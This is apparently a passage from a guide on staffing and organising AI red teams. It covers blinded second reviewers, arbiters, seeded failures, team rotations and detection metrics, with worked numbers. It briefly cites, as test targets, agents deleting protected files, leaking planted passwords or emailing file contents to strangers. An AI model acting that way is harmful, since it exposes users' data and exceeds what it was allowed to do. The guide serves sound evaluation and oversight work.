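None of these studies tested the predictions about rare failures, blinded second reviewers or night work. The programming experiment provides slight evidence about long sessions. People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. But between the halves the researchers showed them their results, which some said made them more suspicious, and by the second half they had also had more practice. If tiredness had any effect over those six tasks, feedback and practice outweighed it.

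## How to organise a red team

Nobody has run a trial comparing ways to organise a red team, so a practical arrangement has to borrow from other fields and fill the gaps with judgement. The table sets out one arrangement. "Trials" means that researchers compared the options directly, though with people doing other work. "Analogy" means that researchers studied a similar problem without comparing these exact options. "Judgement" means that there is little or no data.

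| Decision | Arrangement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who devises attacks | Each person lists attacks alone before the team meets | Trials (brainstorming) |
| What brief they get | People and automated attackers work from different briefs | Analogy |
| Who judges | Someone who did not write the attack | Judgement |
| What a second reviewer sees | Only the transcript, not the first answer | Trials (breast screening) |
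| When the tool's output appears | After the reviewer has recorded an answer | Analogy |
| Who arbitrates | One person who is new to the transcript | Judgement |
| Sessions | Reviewers choose their breaks and stop after about an hour | Analogy |
| Seeded cases | About 10 known failures per 1,000 transcripts, half of which the tool passes | Analogy |
| Records | The team keeps every first judgement unchanged | Judgement |

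### Reasons for the less obvious choices

People who write an attack know what it was meant to achieve, so they may read success into an ambiguous reply or overlook a harm they were not looking for. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI system's output should approve it. In a red team, developers benefit when a transcript passes and attackers may benefit when it fails, so neither should give the first judgement.

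An experiment with text gives some support for hiding the tool's output. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated sentences with help from an AI assistant. When the assistant's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters. An automated judge that explains its label gives a reviewer much the same kind of help. But the experiment measured accuracy only on examples where the AI was not very confident, so the AI was probably wrong more often than it would be in an ordinary queue. Showing raters two opposing arguments seemed to reduce the problem, which might suit a team that has to show some output from the start.

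*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. It also describes hybridisation, an alternative that combines separate labels from people and AI. A red team can do this by treating its AI tool as another reader. Reviewers can still see the tool's label after they give their own, and may then add a report but not withdraw one.

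The arbiter should record a judgement on the transcript before learning who reported it. The Stockholm group may have dismissed some cases because only the AI had flagged them. The arbiter should then be told who reported it, because two separate reports are stronger evidence than one.

The one-hour limit is a compromise. Mammogram readers in England showed no clear loss of sensitivity over two hours, but the results for breast MRI, which takes longer to read, were less reassuring. Someone who watches an AI agent live should probably work in turns of no more than 30 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against productivity targets that reward people for approving more output, since a reviewer with a quota has a reason to skim.

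### One batch under six arrangements

Suppose a team has 3,000 transcripts, of which 60 contain real failures. A tool flags 300, including 42 of the failures, which leaves 18 failures among the 2,700 it doesn't flag. An unaided reviewer finds 70% of failures, whether or not the tool flagged them. A reviewer who can see the flags finds 90% of the flagged failures and 40% of the unflagged ones. Within each of these two groups, misses are independent of one another.

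An arbiter rereads every transcript that a reviewer reports, just as some British screening services send every recall to arbitration. If the tool acts as a separate reader, the arbiter also rereads everything the tool flags. The arbiter keeps every real failure. To compare the hours, suppose a first reading takes two minutes and the arbiter's takes five, and each reviewer wrongly reports 3% of the harmless transcripts.

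| Arrangement | Failures found (of 60) | Transcripts the arbiter reads | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 42 | 300 | 25 |
| One unaided reviewer | 42 | 130 | 111 |
| One reviewer with flags in view | 45 | 133 | 111 |
| Two reviewers with flags in view | 53.1 | 227 | 219 |
| One blinded reviewer plus the tool | 54.6 | 393 | 133 |
| Two blinded reviewers plus the tool | 58.4 | 475 | 240 |

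One reviewer who sees the flags finds 0.9 × 42 + 0.4 × 18 = 45 failures. Two such reviewers together miss 1% of the flagged failures and 36% of the unflagged ones, so they find 53.1. If the tool is a separate reader, all 42 flagged failures reach the arbiter. One blinded reviewer adds 0.7 × 18 = 12.6, for a total of 54.6, and two blinded reviewers add 0.91 × 18 = 16.4, for a total of 58.4.

One blinded reviewer plus the tool therefore finds slightly more failures than two reviewers who can see the tool's flags, in about 60% of the time. This pairing also finds 9.6 more failures than one reviewer who can see the flags. About four of these are flagged failures that the reviewer would have dismissed but the arbiter keeps. The other five or so are unflagged failures that the reviewer would have missed after seeing that the tool had passed them.

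In this example, the tool is as good as a second person because each finds 70% of failures. Two blinded reviewers without the tool would also find 54.6 failures, but they would need 219 hours.

Each additional reviewer finds fewer new failures. Adding one blinded reviewer to the tool takes about 9 hours per extra failure found, while adding a second takes about 28, because most of the failures the second reviewer finds have already reached the arbiter.

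The team could save ten hours by giving the blinded reviewer only the 2,700 unflagged transcripts, since the arbiter will read the others anyway. But the reviewer would then know that the tool had flagged none of these transcripts, and the share containing a failure would drop from 2% to 0.67%. Both changes would probably make the reviewer more likely to miss failures.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

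The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the row where unflagged failures are harder to find, a blinded reviewer finds only half of them but still finds 70% of all failures.

| Assumption | One unaided | One with flags | Two with flags | One blinded plus tool | Two blinded plus tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 42 | 45 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Flags cause no extra misses | 42 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
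| Unflagged failures are harder | 42 | 45 | 53.1 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| Tool flags only 21 failures | 42 | 34.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 56.5 |

Two reviewers who can see the flags would find more failures than one blinded reviewer plus the tool if each of them found more than about 47% of the unflagged failures, rather than the assumed 40%. They would also find more if a blinded reviewer found fewer than about 62% of those failures, rather than the assumed 70%. Neither change is large, and no study gives a good estimate of these figures for transcripts. The difference in time is more dependable, since two people take 86 hours longer.

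Showing the tool's flags to a single reviewer helps only if the tool catches enough failures, which in this example means at least 36 of the 60. With a worse tool, the reviewer would do better without seeing its output.

The least realistic assumption is that the arbiter keeps every real failure. Suppose the arbiter keeps all the failures that were reported twice but only 70% of those reported once. Two reviewers who see the flags would then find 48.2 failures, and one blinded reviewer plus the tool would find 47.0. The blinded arrangement loses more because about 25 of its failures are reported only once, compared with 16 for the two reviewers. It falls behind once the arbiter dismisses more than one in six of the failures reported only once.

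Two blinded reviewers plus the tool rank first in every case, though their lead almost disappears if flags cause no extra misses. The two reviewers may also miss more of the same failures than the example assumes. If they missed exactly the same unflagged failures, the second reviewer would add 107 hours of work and find nothing new.

### When to use a second reviewer

Spending 28 hours to find one more failure may be worthwhile if the failure could help someone build a weapon, but it is hard to justify for a mild insult. The team usually knows which attacks were aimed at the worst harms, so it can send only those transcripts to a second reviewer. Rereading 600 of them would add about 21 hours, including the arbiter's time. If failures are as common in these transcripts as in the rest, finding each extra one would still take about 28 hours.

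A team that normally reads only the transcripts its tool flags should also have two blinded people read a random sample of the rest. This can reveal failures that the tool missed and nobody would otherwise notice, but a small sample can't rule out a low failure rate. If the reviewers find no failures in 300 unflagged transcripts, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 27 failures in 2,700 unflagged transcripts. That upper limit (at 95% confidence) is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, and it assumes that the reviewers miss nothing.

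Double review is also useful when the criteria are vague. Two people could judge the first 200 transcripts separately, discuss their disagreements and write a rule for each kind. For categories where they then agree, one reviewer may be enough. In a guide reproduced by breached.company (2025), the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) recommends setting thresholds that separate normal variation in a model's replies from a security problem. Without such a threshold, two reviewers might disagree about whether one bad reply in 50 attempts counts as a failure.

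One reviewer is usually enough when a program can confirm the failure, for example by checking whether an AI agent deleted a protected file or revealed a planted password. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the output.

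But the program has to examine every transcript. If it only checks attacks that a reviewer has already reported, it removes false alarms but doesn't catch the ones reviewers missed. It also finds only what its author specified. An agent might leave the protected file unchanged but email its contents to a stranger, so someone should still read a share of the transcripts for other kinds of harm.

### Time, learning and staffing

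In the example, hiding the tool's flags from the first reviewer adds 22 hours of work and finds 9.6 more failures, at a little over two hours each. One reviewer spends 100 hours on first readings whether or not the flags are visible. The arbiter spends the extra hours dealing with the tool's false alarms.

The objection is stronger against reading any unflagged transcripts. The tool and the arbiter find 42 failures in 25 hours, and a team looking for mild harms might reasonably stop there. It should still check a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because it has no equivalent of the follow-up that revealed missed cancers in the MASAI trial.

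Keeping reviewers separate could also slow learning, since people improve by seeing how colleagues judge the same material. But the separation only has to last until both reviewers have answered, so they can compare judgements and see the tool's labels at the end of each session. A beginner who misunderstands a rule may still repeat the mistake for an hour, so new reviewers should start on practice transcripts with known answers and immediate feedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest training material that becomes more severe in stages, which would also prepare people for disturbing content.

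Blinded reading may also help people keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. A reviewer who judges each transcript before seeing the tool's label gets this practice as part of the job.

Small teams may not be able to spare enough people for the full method. Of the red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed, 13 gave the size of their team. Ten of these teams had between six and 15 members, and the smallest had four. Even a lone reviewer can use part of the method, by judging every transcript first and then rereading those that the tool flagged but the reviewer had passed. If this second look raises detection of flagged failures to 90%, and the reviewer never withdraws a report, the reviewer finds 50.4 failures in total instead of 45.

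### A team of three

Three people can keep attacking, judging and arbitrating separate by rotating the roles within each batch. Each person writes the attacks for 1,000 transcripts.

| Writes the attacks | Gives the first judgement | Arbitrates |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | B |

Nobody judges their own attacks, and every report goes to someone who has not seen the transcript. With the tool as a separate reader, each person spends about 33 hours on first readings and 11 hours on arbitration. If they judge for 15 hours a week, a batch takes about three weeks.

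The person who writes the attacks can also add ten known failures to their own 1,000 transcripts, because the other two people won't know which ones they are. This raises the share of transcripts with a failure from 2% to about 3%.

In this rotation, C always gets B's reports and may grow used to B's habits, so the team should reverse the order for the next batch. Three people are also unlikely to know enough about medicine, malware and extremist slang, so they will need outside experts for some transcripts. One of the three should have the final say on what counts as harm, or the same argument about definitions could come up with every batch.

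### A team of twelve

A team of twelve is large enough for two blinded reviewers to judge every transcript. Four people write attacks, six judge in three pairs, one arbitrates and one leads. The leader maintains the definition of harm, adds transcripts with known failures and analyses the results, but doesn't judge transcripts, because the leader knows which ones were added.

Each pair covers 1,000 transcripts, so each reviewer reads for about 33 hours and the arbiter for about 40. At 15 hours a week, the work also takes less than three weeks. A team of twelve therefore doesn't finish much sooner than a team of three, but under the original assumptions it finds 58.4 failures instead of 54.6.

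The attackers should split into two pairs with different briefs. The two reviewers in a pair should also use different methods where they can.

People should switch between attacking and judging after each batch. This gives attackers a rest from playing malicious users and lets reviewers learn which attacks are currently working. Switching roles also leaves some expertise unused for a while, so a biology specialist might keep judging transcripts about biology while everyone else rotates.

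Another firm might prefer to bring in outsiders. One red teamer told Ren and colleagues that their company recruits particularly aggressive users and places them among its professionals. These users could contribute unfamiliar attacks, but they would need training before judging transcripts.

### Published guidance on staffing

Published guidance is mostly about who should be on the team and what they should know. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends a mix of security specialists, experts in the product's field and ordinary users who did not help to build it. It advises teams to consider switching assignments between rounds to get fresh perspectives and keep people creative, and to allow time for learning the new task. The twelve-person arrangement follows this advice. Microsoft doesn't give a team size or session length, or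 discuss a second reviewer.

Microsoft also suggests a shared spreadsheet where red teamers can read one another's examples to get ideas and avoid duplicates. Reading others' examples conflicts with keeping first lists and judgements separate, and avoiding duplicates removes the overlap that capture-recapture needs. The team could keep each person's entries private until everyone has finished a first round, then open the spreadsheet.

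The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) says a team should have a leader, people who plan and carry out attacks, and experts on the AI system and its field. The attackers must be independent of the manager who develops or provides the system, though that manager supplies information and later fixes the weaknesses. An organisation that lacks qualified people can hire a third party. Independence from the manager protects the team from pressure to pass the system, but it doesn't stop two reviewers from copying each other.

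In Europe, companies that sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* must have independent external evaluators test their models. They can claim an exemption if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Here too, "independent" describes the evaluator's relationship with the company, so outside evaluators who work from the company's list of risks could still miss the same failures as its staff.

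CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* points out that companies choose their red teams based on what harm they predict a model might do. If a company doesn't expect its chatbot to give dangerous medical advice, it may not hire anyone who would recognise such advice. OWASP's guide quotes advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to use people with varied backgrounds who know the setting where the model will operate.

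These organisations had little standard practice to draw on. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reports that teams ranged from subject experts to random samples of community members and even language models, with very different amounts of time and computing power. In April 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project to write common guidance, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. Drawing on tests of more than 100 Microsoft products, Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) conclude that automation can help cover more risks but that human involvement is crucial. The arrangements above use both people and automation, though no trial has established the right balance.

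### What to measure

OWASP's guide recommends tracking how many weaknesses a team finds, how long it takes to find them, how much of the system it covers, how many reports are false alarms and how well the fixes work. None of these measures shows what reviewers missed. The discovery rate can also rise because the model got worse or because the team chose easier attacks.

OWASP has since released a newer manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, the manual's measures include recall (the machine-learning term for sensitivity) and pass@k (the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds). Measuring recall requires seeded cases.

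| Measure | How to obtain it | What to do if the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Seeds found, separately for those the tool flags and passes | Retrain reviewers or change the brief |
| Joint misses | Seeds that both reviewers miss | Pair people who use different methods |
| Arbiter's errors | Seeds that a reader reports and the arbiter dismisses | Let two separate reports stand without arbitration |
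| Influence of the tool | Answers before and after its label appears | Stop showing the label |
| Agreement | Cohen's kappa for each kind of harm | Clarify the definition |
| Effect of long sessions | Detection and false alarms by position in a shuffled queue | Shorten sessions |
| Overlap between attackers | Weaknesses that appear on more than one list | Write new briefs or recruit outsiders |
| Cost | Hours per confirmed failure, by severity | Move the second reviewer to other transcripts |

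Confirmed failures are a ready source of seeds. They can also be starting points for large measurement datasets, which is how Microsoft used examples from weekly red-team sprints (Frontier Model Forum, 2023).

A single batch gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If reviewers find about 70% of 30 seeds, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. The team needs about 80 seeds, or three batches, to narrow it to 10 points. Separate estimates for flagged and unflagged failures would take about twice as long. Results for individual reviewers will be even less certain, so the team should use them cautiously.

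Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. With so few seeds, acting on a single miss would be too strict, because even a fully alert reviewer with 70% sensitivity has a 97% chance of missing at least one of ten seeds. A team should act only on a sustained fall in a reviewer's sensitivity.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for signs such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate, fewer disagreements with the AI and fewer requests for more information. These are easy to collect, but a reviewer might also speed up through practice, or disagree less because the tool has improved. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. If sensitivity affects someone's pay, for example, they can raise their sensitivity by reporting nearly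 everything, so the team should always look at false alarms too.

Because reviewers answer before they see the tool's output, the team can work out what the reviewers and the tool would each have found alone, as the Stockholm researchers did. The team would still need a randomised comparison to learn how well reviewers would have done if they had seen the tool's flags from the start.

The team should also trace every failure discovered after the model's release. If nobody tried that kind of attack, the team needs new briefs or different attackers. If a transcript contained the failure and nobody reported it, the problem is in the judging. If someone reported it, the first judgements will show who noticed it and whether the arbiter dismissed it or the developers left it unfixed.
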